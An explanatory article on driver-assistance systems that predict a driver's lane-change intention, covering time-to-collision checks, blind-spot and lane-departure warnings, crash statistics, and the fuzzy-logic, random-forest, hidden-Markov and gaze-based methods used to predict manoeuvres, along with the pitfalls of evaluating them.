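# Lane-change warnings and approval displays triggered by a prediction of the driver's next manoeuvre

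## What is an intention-triggered lane-change warning, and why would a driver need one?

An intention-triggered lane-change warning is a driver-assistance function that uses the last few seconds of driving to estimate whether the driver is about to change lanes, then chooses which warning to show based on that estimate. Some versions add an approval display, an image or signal indicating that the manoeuvre the driver seems to intend looks safe. The blind-spot lights and lane-departure alerts in many new cars are similar, but they respond to traffic and lane markings and depend very little on what the driver means to do.

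A driver in the right-hand lane of a motorway is doing 100 km/h and coming up behind a lorry doing 82. The left lane looks free. She glances at the mirror and eases left without signalling. She has missed a car twenty metres behind her in that lane, approaching at 118 km/h, perhaps because she looked a second too early. Her blind-spot monitor may already have a small light on in the door mirror, but she has stopped noticing it because it comes on many times an hour when she isn't planning to change lanes.

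An intention-triggered system would deal with this in four parts. First, sensors record her speed, steering and heading, along with the distance and speed of the vehicles around her. Software then turns those signals into an intention estimate, which is a guess, often with a probability, about whether she is about to change left, change right or keep the lane. A traffic-risk check works out whether that manoeuvre would bring her too close to another vehicle. Finally, a display presents the message, which might be a symbol on the windscreen, a sound or a spoken phrase. The gate is the rule that uses the estimate to show, withhold or retime a message. A blind-spot light that depends only on the surrounding traffic is an ungated warning. *A Lane Change Assistance System Based on Prediction of Driver Intention* (Tanshi and Söffker, 2024) describes a system with all four parts, built at the University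 of Duisburg-Essen and tested with drivers in a simulator.

### Time to collision

The risk check in such systems usually rests on time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing:

TTC = *d* / (*v*_rear − *v*_front)

Here *d* is the gap in metres, and the two speeds are those of the vehicle behind and the vehicle in front, in metres per second. The car in the left lane is travelling 18 km/h (5 m/s) faster than the driver's car. With a gap of 20 m, the TTC is 20 / 5 = 4 seconds if neither car changes speed.

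Tanshi and Söffker put the average highway lane change at 2.5 s and consider it safe if the TTC between the leading and following vehicles is at least 3 s. By that standard, the driver needs a TTC of 5.5 s when she starts. She has 4 s, so she would reach the left lane with a TTC of 1.5 s and a gap of 7.5 m.

If a car is directly beside hers and moving at exactly her speed, the gap isn't closing, so the TTC is infinite. Yet steering left would cause a collision almost at once. A lane-change check must therefore also detect whether the space alongside is occupied, as blind-spot monitors already do.

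### What blind-spot and lane-departure systems do now

A blind-spot monitor typically uses radar sensors in the rear bumper to detect a vehicle beside or just behind the car, and lights a symbol in or near the door mirror. A lane-departure warning uses a camera to follow the lane markings, and alerts the driver with a light, sound or vibration when the car drifts towards or over a line. Lane keeping assistance also steers the car back.

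NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) gives the clearest public description of what these warnings should do. The programme, run by the US road-safety regulator, tests new cars and publishes the results for buyers. In its blind-spot tests, the car travels at 72 km/h while another vehicle either moves in alongside at the same speed or passes at 80 to 105 km/h. A visual signal must appear in the mirror or on the windscreen pillar within a set time. If the turn signal is on, the light must also escalate, for instance from steady to flashing, or a second kind of warning must be added. A car must pass all 20 tests to get credit.

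In the lane-departure tests, the car drifts towards a line at between 0.2 and 0.6 m/s. The system passes only if it alerts the driver when the car is within 0.75 m of the line and before it is 0.3 m past it. The earliest permissible alert therefore comes about 1.25 s before the car reaches the line at the fastest drift, and just under 4 s before at the slowest.

The US programme has included lane-departure warning since 2011. Blind-spot warning was due to join it with model year 2026, but NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) delayed the change to model year 2027 after carmakers asked for more time. Cars from model year 2026 that pass still get early credit. Blind-spot warning is already on more than half of new US vehicles, according to MITRE, a non-profit research company.

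Both systems leave all of the driving to the person, which places them at Level 0, the bottom of the scale that the engineering society SAE uses for vehicle automation. A Level 0 car may give warnings or intervene momentarily, but the human steers and controls the speed. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, called partial automation, it handles both, but the driver must supervise throughout. At Levels 3 and 4 the car does the driving under set conditions. According to Gu (2022), in *How to choose features to improve prediction performance in lane-changing intention*, a Level 3 driver must take over when the car requests it, but a Level 4 driver need not. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could. The driver behind the lorry is at Level 0, as were the participants in the Duisburg-Essen simulator.

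### The turn signal as a crude intention cue

Existing systems have one source of information about what the driver wants, the turn signal. A blind-spot monitor that flashes when the signal is on treats it as a sign that the driver intends to change lanes, and so do the many lane-departure warnings that stay quiet when the car leaves its lane on the signalled side. The signal is a sensible choice because it costs a carmaker almost nothing to read and is, according to Lin and Bao's *The Effect of Turn Signal Onset on Lateral Performance Measures*, "the most direct indicator" of an intention to change lanes.

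Drivers often change lanes without using the turn signal. In the best-known count, Richard Ponziani's field study *Turn Signal Usage Rate Results* (2012), observers recorded whether vehicles signalled in situations that called for it, without the drivers knowing. The study covered about 12,000 manoeuvres over 23 months, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *Study links failure to use turn signals to distracted driving*. Drivers omitted the signal in 48% of lane changes and 25% of turns, according to Automotive Fleet's *Video Tip* (2016). The figures are old and depend on observers' judgement of when a signal was necessary, but even a much lower rate would leave many lane changes unsignalled.

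A report for NHTSA drew on a study that recorded 241 people driving their own cars around Washington, DC, for 12 to 13 months each. It identified 135 lane-change events, made up of 3 crashes and 132 near-crashes. Drivers had signalled in 85% of the planned changes to the left, but in only 24% of the unplanned ones. The sample is small and excludes uneventful lane changes. Still, it suggests that the turn signal is least reliable as a cue in hurried, unplanned changes, when the driver has had the least time to look.

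### Crashes, and how many of them the warnings prevent

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) cites a projection of 36,640 US road deaths in 2025, down 6.7% from 2024. Tanshi and Söffker, relying on a 2015 NHTSA summary, attribute about 9% of fatal accidents to lane changes and merging. Gu gives roughly 863,100 sideswipe crashes of all severities in the United States in 2018. This is an imperfect measure of lane-change crashes, because some sideswipes come from drifting and some lane changes end in rear-end or angle collisions.

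The number of sideswipes gives a sense of scale and casts doubt on the turn-signal study's much-repeated claim that neglected signals cause about 2 million crashes a year. That would be more than twice the number of all sideswipes, though the claim also covers turns.

Several groups have measured how much the existing systems help. The most relevant result for lane changes is in *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers. IIHS compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without each system. Its newer analysis, *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), uses insurance claims for Mazdas of model years 2015 to 2023. The largest data set for lane departure covers 98 million vehicles and is in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance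 Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA.

| System | What the researchers counted | Reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot warning | Lane-change crashes | 14% (with injuries: 23%, not statistically significant) | IIHS, 2017 |
| Blind-spot warning with rear cross-traffic alert | Claims for damage to others' property | nearly 10% (injury claims: 13%) | IIHS, 2026 |
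| Lane-departure warning | Single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes | 11% (with injuries: 21%) | IIHS, 2017 |
| Lane-departure warning alone | Single-vehicle road departures | 2%, not statistically significant | PARTS, 2025 |
| Lane-departure warning with lane keeping assistance | Single-vehicle road departures | 5% (moderate or worse injuries: 9%) | PARTS, 2025 |

The two estimates for lane-departure warning alone differ partly because they count different crashes. PARTS left out sideswipes because, in a collision between two cars, the analysts couldn't tell which one had left its lane. Drivers' habits also lower the figures. PARTS knew only whether a car had the feature when it left the factory, and IIHS notes that American drivers frequently switch lane-departure warning off. Some drivers can't respond to any alert. Of the 631 lane-drift crashes that IIHS researchers examined, 34%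 involved someone physically incapacitated, for instance asleep or ill. An estimate of intention would do little for these drivers, because they weren't intending any manoeuvre.

The 14% figure has been the standard one for blind-spot warning for years, and a June 2025 presentation on the website of the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, still used it. The Mazda result points the same way but is harder to interpret, because the cars came with both blind-spot detection and rear cross-traffic alert, which helps when reversing out of a parking space.

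IIHS calculated in 2017 that blind-spot warning on every passenger vehicle would prevent about 50,000 police-reported crashes a year. If that is a 14% reduction, there are roughly 350,000 lane-change crashes a year, and about six in seven would still happen. Jessica Cicchino, who ran the IIHS studies, said of the warnings' limits that "it's still up to the driver to pay attention to that information." None of these studies recorded whether the warning came on, whether it came in time or whether the driver had signalled, so we can't tell from them how many of the remaining crashes a better-timed or better-chosen warning would have prevented. The case for adding an intention estimate is based on reasoning about how the warnings work and on tests with drivers.

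### Too late, or about the wrong car

Suppose the driver behind the lorry has both of today's systems switched on. She hasn't signalled, so her blind-spot light never escalates. The lane-departure alert can come only once the car is within three quarters of a metre of the line, which in a deliberate lane change leaves her little more than a second, and it warns her only about crossing the line, which she already knows she is doing. If software had recognised the manoeuvre when it began, she could have been warned about the approaching car some 2.5 s before crossing, based on Tanshi and Söffker's average. The time between a correct prediction and the moment the car crosses the lane line is called the lead time, and nearly all the timing benefit of an intention estimate depends on how long it is.

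An ungated monitor also gives warnings that are correct but irrelevant to the driver. In dense traffic there is a vehicle in the next lane for much of the journey, and the monitor reports it whether or not the driver wants to move there. Tanshi and Söffker argue that such warnings may teach drivers to ignore warnings in general, and they assume that linking warnings to the intended manoeuvre will raise compliance, meaning that drivers act when a warning appears. Lane-departure alerts have a similar problem, because a driver who changes lanes on purpose without signalling gets an alert meant for unintentional departures.

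A gate could address both problems, but with different risks. To warn earlier, the system has to act on weak signs of a lane change, so it will sometimes warn about a manoeuvre that never comes. Cutting unnecessary alarms means staying silent when the system predicts that the driver will keep the lane, and if it has missed her intention, she gets no warning when she needs one. The second error is more worrying, so a rule for suppressing a warning or a steering correction needs more care than a rule for adding one.

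The usefulness of the warning then depends on how early the system can correctly estimate the driver's intention. Gu distinguishes predicting an intention, which means identifying it before the vehicle starts the manoeuvre, from detecting it once the manoeuvre has started. Before the manoeuvre, the driver first forms the intention, say by deciding that the left lane is faster, and then prepares to act on it. When a lane change is mandatory, as when a route requires an exit, the surrounding traffic may not show the reason for it. The prediction is based on whatever signs the driver gives while preparing.

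## How can a car tell that its driver is about to change lanes?

No sensor measures a driver's intention, which Tanshi and Söffker call "an internal state of mind that cannot be read". In *Algorithm for driver intention detection with Fuzzy Logic and Edit Distance*, Heine, Sylla and colleagues argue that software can only infer it, with some probability, from what the driver does. The software relies on recordings in which a person or a rule has marked each stretch as "about to change left", "about to change right" or "keeping the lane". If it estimates that a driver intends to change left, for example, the current readings resemble the stretches marked "about to change left".

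Deng's 2020 doctoral thesis from the Duisburg-Essen group, *Improved machine learning approaches for individualized human assistance, supervision, and behavior prediction*, defines behaviour as what a driver does and intention as what the driver means to do. The two can differ. The driver behind the lorry might decide to pull out, then see the car in the left lane and stay where she is. Or she might drift left because she is tired, without meaning to change lanes. McCall, Wipf and colleagues pointed out in *Lane Change Intent Analysis Using Robust Operators and Sparse Bayesian Learning* (2005) that many so-called intention systems only forecast whether the car's path will cross the line. Such a system treats the drift as a planned lane change. If engineers check an intention system's predictions against a record of line crossings, they will count a correct detection of the abandoned plan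 as a false alarm.

People can often predict a manoeuvre by watching the driver. In *Driving Maneuver Prediction Based on Driver Behavior Observation*, four trained observers did so correctly in 97% of cases, although agreement between them ranged from weak to perfect. *Human-Like Lane Change Decision Model for Autonomous Vehicles* similarly used video of eye and head movements, the turn signal and the surrounding traffic to find "failed" lane changes, which drivers intended but never carried out. A car has access to roughly the same evidence, and some of it becomes available earlier than the rest.

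### What the car can measure, and when

The earliest sign comes from the surrounding traffic. The driver is closing on the lorry at 5 m/s, so at a distance of 100 m she has 20 s before she reaches it. The car can calculate this from its radar before she has decided anything, but it shows only that she has a reason to change lanes, and she may slow down instead. In *Modeling Slow Lead Vehicle Lane Changing*, the best simple model combined the time to collision with the vehicle ahead, the distances to vehicles in the next lane and the turn signal.

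A car can also monitor the driver's eyes and head. Researchers have seen drivers check their mirrors and blind spots as early as 15 s before the car starts to move sideways, according to *Active training and driving-specific feedback improve older drivers' visual search*. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) credits Doshi and Trivedi with showing in 2009 that gaze and head movement can reveal a manoeuvre earlier than the car's motion alone. But drivers also check their mirrors when they don't intend to change lanes, and *Investigating Lane Change Behaviors and Difficulties for Senior Drivers* found that many drivers of all ages made no side-mirror or over-the-shoulder check before they began a lane change.

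The turn signal is a much clearer sign, but it often comes late or not at all. In 31,211 overtaking manoeuvres from 130 instrumented vehicles, Lin and Bao found that drivers signalled in about 70% of lane changes. In half of those, they signalled only after the manoeuvre had begun, so the signal came first in only about 35% of all lane changes.

Steering is harder to leave out than the turn signal. Deng compared the two cues for seven drivers in the Duisburg-Essen simulator, measuring how long each came before the centre of the car crossed into the new lane. On average the signal came 2.4 to 2.9 s before the crossing, depending on the driver, and the steering movement 1.9 to 2.6 s before. One driver signalled almost a second before steering and another only 0.13 s before. Heine and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which the signal is early but sometimes missing and the steering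 angle is dependable but late, and they recommend combining the two. The steering cue is available only while the driver is doing the steering.

The car's position in its lane changes last, because the car has to turn slightly before it can move across. Small sideways movements also happen in ordinary driving, so *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) adds measures of consistency and hesitation to separate them from real preparation. Under these measures, a lane change is more likely when sideways speed and heading both point towards a gap that stays open, and less likely when the heading swings back or the car drifts out and then returns to the middle of the lane.

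None of the motion cues appear until the driver starts moving the car. *Mind2Drive* (2026) tried to detect the intention earlier by recording drivers' brain activity with EEG on real roads. That may be useful for studying how intentions form, but few people will wear scalp electrodes for everyday driving.

### From 24 measurements to one of three answers

Tanshi and Söffker's predictor, a fuzzy random forest, uses data on traffic and the car's own motion but not on the driver's eyes. It has 24 inputs, which the simulator can record 20 times a second.

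| Group | Inputs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's own car | Speed, heading angle, steering-wheel angle | 3 |
| Its settings and lane | Turn signal, gear, current lane number | 3 |
| Speed of surrounding vehicles | Ahead, behind, and diagonally ahead and behind on both sides | 6 |
| Distance to the same six vehicles | Up to 250 m | 6 |
| Time to collision with the same six | Up to 12 s | 6 |

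Three quarters of the inputs describe other vehicles. None describes the pedals, which were part of a 26-input version in Deng's thesis, or the car's position within its lane.

The "fuzzy" part of the method deals with the fact that words like "close" have no sharp edge. Under an ordinary rule, a time to collision of 3.9 s might count as short and one of 4.1 s as medium, although no driver would notice the difference. A fuzzy set lets a value belong to both, each to a degree between 0 and 1. Tanshi and Söffker use sets shaped like a trapezoid. Four thresholds, *a*₁ to *a*₄, define each one, and the degree of membership *μ* of a measurement *x* is:

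| Where *x* lies | *μ*(*x*) |
|---|---|
| Below *a*₁ | 0 |
| From *a*₁ to *a*₂ | (*x* − *a*₁) / (*a*₂ − *a*₁) |
| From *a*₂ to *a*₃ | 1 |
| From *a*₃ to *a*₄ | (*a*₄ − *x*) / (*a*₄ − *a*₃) |
| *a*₄ or above | 0 |

When the driver is 25 m behind the lorry and closing at 5 m/s, her time to collision is 5 s. With illustrative thresholds, "short" has full membership up to *a*₃ = 4 s and falls to zero at *a*₄ = 8 s, while "medium" rises from zero at *a*₁ = 4 s to full membership at *a*₂ = 8 s. Her 5 s is then short to the degree (8 − 5) / (8 − 4) = 0.75 and medium to the degree (5 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.25.

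The real system gets its thresholds from a clustering algorithm that finds where the recorded values of each variable bunch together. Heine and colleagues instead use more and narrower fuzzy sets in the range where a signal such as the steering angle changes fast. Lane number, turn signal and gear need no fuzzy sets because they are already whole numbers. If each of the other 21 inputs had three sets, the 24 measurements would become 63 degrees of membership plus the three whole numbers.

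This list of numbers goes to the random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions. The first might be whether the time to collision with the vehicle ahead is "short" to a degree above 0.6. If it is, the next might be whether the steering angle is "left" to a degree above 0.3, and a second yes might lead to the answer "change left". Every path through a tree ends at one of three answers: change left, change right or keep the lane.

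An algorithm builds the trees from recorded driving, and a single tree built this way tends to fit quirks of the recording that won't come up again. The forest gets round this by making its trees different from one another in two ways:

- Each tree learns from its own bootstrap sample. The algorithm draws rows at random from the training data and puts each one back before drawing the next, so some rows turn up several times and others never. If the sample is as large as the original data, it will contain about 63% of the different rows.
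- At each question, the algorithm considers only a random handful of the inputs and picks whichever of them best separates the three classes.

Each tree then predicts a manoeuvre for the current moment, and the most common prediction becomes the estimate. With 30 trees, Deng's default, 19 might predict a left change, nine lane keeping and two a right change, so the estimate would be a left change. The 19 out of 30 could also serve as a rough measure of confidence, but Tanshi and Söffker's warnings depend only on the predicted class.

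### Where the right answers come from

The algorithm builds the trees from training data in which every row is labelled with the correct answer. Tanshi and Söffker assign the labels by a rule, without asking the drivers. The time from when the driver switches on the turn signal until the centre of the car passes into another lane counts as an intended change to that side. If the driver didn't signal, the last 2.5 s before the centre crosses count instead. All other driving counts as lane keeping.

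If a driver signals left at 60.0 s into the recording and enters the left lane at 63.0 s, the 60 rows in between get the label "change left", at 20 rows a second. Without the signal, the label would start at 60.5 s and cover 50 rows. A mirror check at 57 s counts as lane keeping in both cases, so the forest learns to recognise only the last few seconds before the change. The turn signal is an input and also marks where the label starts, which makes high accuracy easier to reach.

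The group chose 2.5 s because it gave more accurate predictions than windows of 2 or 3 s, or rules based on the angle between the car and the road. Deng's thesis uses two other rules. In her first experiment, she gave each unsignalled lane change the driver's own average window, which was 2.6 s for one participant. In the second, she started from the last significant change in steering angle instead of the turn signal, then moved the start back by one second to allow for the intention that came before the movement. She chose one second because none of the seven drivers she compared had signalled, on average, more than a second before steering.

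A lane-change label can also be based on where the driver looks. *Active Sensing Shapes Real-World Decision-Making through Dynamic Evidence Accumulation* (2026) selected stretches where the driver seemed to want to change lanes and glanced back and forth between the vehicle ahead and another vehicle. It marked the start of the decision as one second before the first look at that other vehicle. A system trained on this label would predict something different from the Duisburg-Essen forest, even though both predictions would be called a lane-change intention.

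### A personal model or one for everybody?

Tanshi and Söffker trained a separate forest for each of the 22 drivers who received the warnings, because drivers differ, as the turn-signal timings show. A model trained on a driver who signals a second before steering may be badly timed for one who does both at once. Each driver came to the laboratory beforehand and drove the simulator for 25 to 35 minutes, and both the fuzzy sets and the trees were built from that drive alone.

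Half an hour of data at 20 rows a second comes to 36,000 rows, but consecutive rows are nearly identical, and very few show a lane change. If a driver changed lanes 40 times in the half hour, with 2.5 s labelled each time, the lane changes would take up 100 of the 1,800 seconds. Deng notes that random forests work better with large training sets than with small ones. The practice drive also took place in clear weather, with 20% of the other vehicles driving aggressively, while the test with warnings had light fog and 50% aggressive vehicles, so the personal models were tested in conditions that were missing from their training data.

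A general model pools data from many people, so a new owner can use it straight away. Heine and colleagues trained the first version of their general model on seven participants and tested it on three others. This is a harder test because the model has no data from the drivers it has to predict. Tanshi and Söffker didn't compare their personal models with a general one, so their study can't show how much the practice drive improved the predictions. A sensible compromise for a carmaker might be to start with a general model and adjust it as the owner drives.

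### Adding a memory

The random forest classifies each moment independently, so its output a twentieth of a second ago does not affect its output now. A hidden Markov model also uses information from earlier moments. It assumes that the driver is always in one of several states that cannot be observed, and that each state makes certain readings more or less likely. Deng and Söffker's *Improved driving behaviors prediction based on Fuzzy Logic-Hidden Markov Model (FL-HMM)* uses the same three manoeuvres as the hidden states.

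The model needs two main sets of probabilities, one for moving from each state to the next and one for seeing each reading in each state. A small example with invented numbers shows how they work together. Ignore right-hand changes, and suppose a driver who is keeping the lane has a 3% chance of switching to a left change by the next reading, while a driver who is changing left has a 90% chance of still doing so. Suppose also that a slight leftward steering angle turns up in 10% of lane-keeping readings and 60% of left-change readings. If the driver was certainly keeping the lane and the model then gets one such reading, the probability of a left change is

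(0.03 × 0.6) / (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.1) = 0.16

A second reading of the same kind raises it to 0.54, and a third to 0.86. A steady movement of the wheel therefore soon raises it much further than a single twitch does.

Deng and Söffker estimate the probabilities from labelled driving and then calculate the most probable sequence of manoeuvres. They divide the work between models. Fuzzy rules first sort the scene into very safe, safe or dangerous, based on the distance and time to collision with the vehicle ahead, and each type of scene has its own hidden Markov model of the surrounding traffic. Another model covers what the driver does with the turn signal, steering wheel and pedals. A weight *w* between 0 and 1 combines the two results:

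*P* = *w* × *P*(scene) + (1 − *w*) × *P*(operation)

If the traffic model gives a left change a probability of 0.7, the operation model gives it 0.2 and the weight *w* is 0.5, the combined probability is 0.45. The operation model is included because drivers sometimes do things the traffic doesn't explain.

The drawback of this approach is that the number of possible combinations grows quickly as variables are added. The traffic models use six times to collision, each divided into six ranges, which makes 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. A 40-minute training drive at 20 readings a second gives 48,000 readings, or about one per combination, and these are split among the three scenes. Deng's thesis addresses this with layers of small models. Each model in the first layer handles one variable, and later layers combine the results.

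Heine and colleagues turn each recorded manoeuvre into a sequence of fuzzy states. They compare the driver's current sequence with the stored ones by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. The closer the match, the more probable the manoeuvre. The stored sequences also show how soon the manoeuvre usually follows. An engineer can inspect every step of the method.

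### Adding the driver's head

McCall and colleagues started from the problem of lane drift. They fitted an Infiniti with cameras and gave their classifier 14 variables. Seven described the car's motion and pedals, five its position on the road, and two the driver's head movement, side to side and up and down. None described other vehicles, so the system could detect signs that a driver was preparing to change lanes but not the traffic that might be the reason.

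At each moment the classifier takes the past second of all these variables as a long list *x* and calculates a score:

*y*(*x*) = *w*₁*φ*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*φ*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₘ*φ*ₘ(*x*)

Each *φ* is a simple function of the readings, and each *w* is a weight that the method learns. An S-shaped function then turns the score into a probability, so that a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and larger scores approach 1. The method is Bayesian because it starts with an assumption about the weights and revises it using the data. It is sparse because it initially assumes that nearly all the weights are zero. The method drops readings that don't help, which keeps the calculation small enough for a car's computer.

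Unlike the three-way vote, this method gives a true probability, so a designer can decide how sure the system must be before it acts. The head-movement variables also help distinguish a planned lane change from a drift, since a drifting driver has no reason to check the mirror. Including them improved the predictions. For example, the paper's combined measure of detections and false alarms rose from 0.86 to 0.95 for predictions made 2.5 s before the lane change. The data came from only three drivers, on curved highways chosen because drifting is more common there.

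### Learning from video and gaze

Engineers chose the variables in all of these systems, but neural networks can learn useful patterns directly from the recordings. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* describes a series of networks that use longer histories and more of the surrounding traffic, including a 2020 system that combined driver, vehicle and traffic data.

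Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, use a network that takes video of the road ahead and video that follows the driver's gaze, and predicts one of seven manoeuvres, including lane changes, turns and stops. Its novelty is a layer of 17 human-readable reasons, such as "road is clear ahead on the left lane", on which the prediction has to be based. An engineer can then check whether the network predicted a left change for a sensible reason. But the network has only 1,568 clips to learn from, and some reasons are very rare in them. The one about nearing a junction with a green light appears just 15 times.

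Gaze is also difficult to measure in an ordinary car. A dashboard camera loses sight of the driver's eyes when the driver looks over a shoulder. Shabani and Farhani (2026), in *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human–Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts*, recorded ten drivers for 10.5 hours and found that the tracker lost their gaze 8.5% of the time, often during blind-spot checks before a turn or merge. Their network uses the last two seconds of tracking and the view of the road to forecast where the driver is looking during these gaps. Its typical error is 10.5°, about the width of a fist at arm's length. That may be accurate enough to distinguish a sideways glance from one straight ahead, but not to tell which of two neighbouring cars the driver is looking at.

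Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, seek that finer detail by combining a cabin camera with a road camera to identify the object the driver is looking at. In recordings of real driving, the system correctly identified 80% of the objects that mattered to the driving task. This general model also has to be calibrated for each driver. Because the road camera faces forwards, the system could detect that the driver was looking at the lorry, but the car coming up behind her in the left lane would be out of view.

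## How early and how reliably can the manoeuvre be predicted?

Tanshi and Söffker report an accuracy of over 99% for the method behind their warnings, and more than 99.6% with the 2.5 s label for unsignalled lane changes. These figures come from a simulator. Drivers also keep their lane most of the time, so a system can score very highly even if it is poor at detecting the few seconds before a lane change.

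### Accuracy, detections and false alarms

To score a predictor of left lane changes, engineers compare its output with the label at each moment. A predicted left change that matches the label is a true positive (TP), and one that contradicts it is a false positive (FP). A left change that the system fails to predict is a false negative (FN), and every other moment is a true negative (TN). Deng calculates three measures from these counts:

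accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The detection rate is the share of real lane changes that the system predicts. The false alarm rate is the share of all other driving in which it wrongly predicts one. A false prediction triggers a warning only if the risk check also finds a vehicle too close.

Suppose the driver behind the lorry spends an hour on the motorway and changes lanes 20 times. The hour contains 1,440 windows of 2.5 s, and 20 of them come just before a lane change. The illustrative numbers below compare two systems that detect 95% of the changes with one that always predicts lane keeping.

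| | 2% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms | Always predicts lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes detected, out of 20 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| False predictions | about 28 | about 6 | 0 |
| Share of predicted changes that are real | 40% | 77% | none predicted |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 99.5% | 98.6% |

There are 71 times as many lane-keeping windows as lane-change windows, so a system that detects 19 out of 20 lane changes with a 2% false alarm rate is still wrong most of the time when it predicts one. A system that never predicts a lane change would have higher overall accuracy. Deng makes this point about unbalanced data in general, and McCall and colleagues call false alarm rates "absolutely essential" for anything that communicates with a driver.

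The false alarm rate also doesn't show how many separate false alarms a driver would get. An hour in the Duisburg-Essen simulator gives 72,000 readings. If a system is wrong in 0.4% of the lane-keeping readings, it makes about 280 errors. These could form a single stretch of 14 s or 280 separate flickers, and the driver would notice the difference.

Lead time also depends on when counting starts. A predicted probability can rise above the threshold, fall back and rise again. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) therefore separates first-touch lead, counted from the first time the probability reaches the threshold, from sustained lead, counted from the time after which it stays at or above it. The method sets the threshold so that at most 5% of lane-keeping vehicles cause a false alarm before measuring the lead. This is the right order because any system can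 gain lead time by lowering its threshold and accepting more false alarms, so a lead time is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

### Where the 99% comes from

The "over 99%" figure comes partly from the group's *Prediction Performance of Lane Changing Behaviors* (2019), which compared four algorithms in the simulator, with and without eye-tracking data. The random forest did best, with an accuracy above 99% for all three manoeuvres when it used both traffic and eye-tracking data. According to Deng's thesis, ten people each drove for 30 minutes while a tracker recorded their blinks, rapid eye movements and point of gaze.

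Eye-tracking data alone predicted manoeuvres poorly. A hidden Markov model, for instance, reached 52% accuracy on lane keeping with gaze data alone and 91% with data on the traffic and the car's own motion. Adding gaze data to the traffic data improved the random forest only marginally. In a live test, adding gaze data made the predictions worse because the eye tracker's data arrived late.

The score above 99% came from tenfold cross-validation, which divides the recordings into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Consecutive readings are so alike that a random division would put a near copy of almost every test reading in the training data, and a forest can do well by memorising those copies. Deng describes the split only as a division into ten sub-datasets, so the size of this effect is unknown. Even a careful split would still test the model on the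 same drive it was trained on.

The turn signal causes a more serious problem. Tanshi and Söffker's system uses it both as an input and to mark the start of a lane-change label, whereas the 2019 experiment used it only for the label. In a signalled lane change, the rule "if the left signal is on, predict a left change" matches the label at every moment from the signal to the crossing, but it never predicts a change before the signal. The forest could learn this rule, so high accuracy doesn't show that the system can predict a lane change before the driver signals.

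Under this labelling, predictions made before the driver signals also count as errors. If the forest predicts a left change one second before the signal, the 20 readings in that second are labelled "keeping the lane", so they count as 20 errors. Tuning a system for accuracy on these labels in effect discourages it from predicting a change before the driver signals.

Deng's live test comes closer to measuring real anticipation, because its forest had no access to the signal. She reports details for one driver, who made 28 lane changes in about ten minutes. Three versions of the forest, which used labels of 2, 2.5 and 3 s for unsignalled changes, correctly predicted 20, 24 and 27 of the 28 respectively, with one, three and three wrong predictions. The 3 s version also predicted earliest, on average about 1.8 s before the signal. This driver usually signalled 2.6 s before the centre of the car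 crossed the line, so the predictions came about 4.4 s before the crossing.

That would be long enough to warn the driver before she moves the wheel. But 28 changes in ten minutes is about eight times the rate in the illustrative hour. If the three wrong predictions were all of lane changes that never came, the same pace would give 18 in an hour. In an hour with 20 real changes, about half of the system's lane-change predictions would then be false. The live test also favoured the 3 s label over the 2.5 s one that Tanshi and Söffker later used.

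### Testing on a separate drive

In Deng's second, harder experiment, 17 people drove for 30 to 40 minutes to train their personal models, then for another 10 to 15 minutes to test them. The 26 inputs now included the turn signal. The random forest's accuracy fell to about 88%. Two methods that Deng developed from hidden Markov models did better, with median accuracies of 91.0% and 93.5%, detection rates of 83.7% and 85.9%, and false alarm rates of 8.9% and 8.4%.

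Here accuracy instead understates how well the methods predicted lane changes. The test drives contained 431 lane changes, each lasting about two seconds, in roughly 170 to 255 minutes of driving. Lane changes therefore took up about 6 to 9% of the time, and a system that always predicted lane keeping would have been right 91 to 94% of the time. The random forest was less accurate than that, yet it correctly predicted 388 of the 431 lane changes, and Deng's two methods predicted 409 and 401.

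Some of the errors may be early predictions. The training labels began one second before the steering movement, but the test labels began with the movement itself. If the model had learned to predict a second early, those predictions would be counted as false alarms. The drop from 99% to 88% therefore has several causes, including a new drive, different drivers and a different label, and how much each contributed is unknown.

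Deng calculated the detection rate every 0.05 s during the last 5 s before the lane change. Her two methods passed 95% only about 1.6 s before a left change and 1.2 s before a right change, and the other methods, including the forest, passed it less than 1 s before. Drivers in the simulator typically started to steer about 2 s before the crossing, so they were typically already turning the wheel by the time even the best methods detected nearly every lane change.

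Tanshi and Söffker give no detection rate, false alarm rate or lead time for the 22 drivers who received the warnings. The only hint is in the questionnaires, where more than half of the drivers said the lane-change approval was not useful, most of them because they had almost completed the manoeuvre before it appeared. Either a late prediction or the strict traffic conditions for showing an approval could explain this.

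### Reliability at each moment before the change

Rastin and Söffker (2024), in *Multi-Level Feature Extraction and Classification for Lane Changing Behavior Prediction*, used a curve instead of a single score. Their method, probability of detection, comes from materials testing, where engineers use it to determine how large a defect must be before an inspection reliably finds it. Rastin and Söffker replaced defect size with the time left before the lane change.

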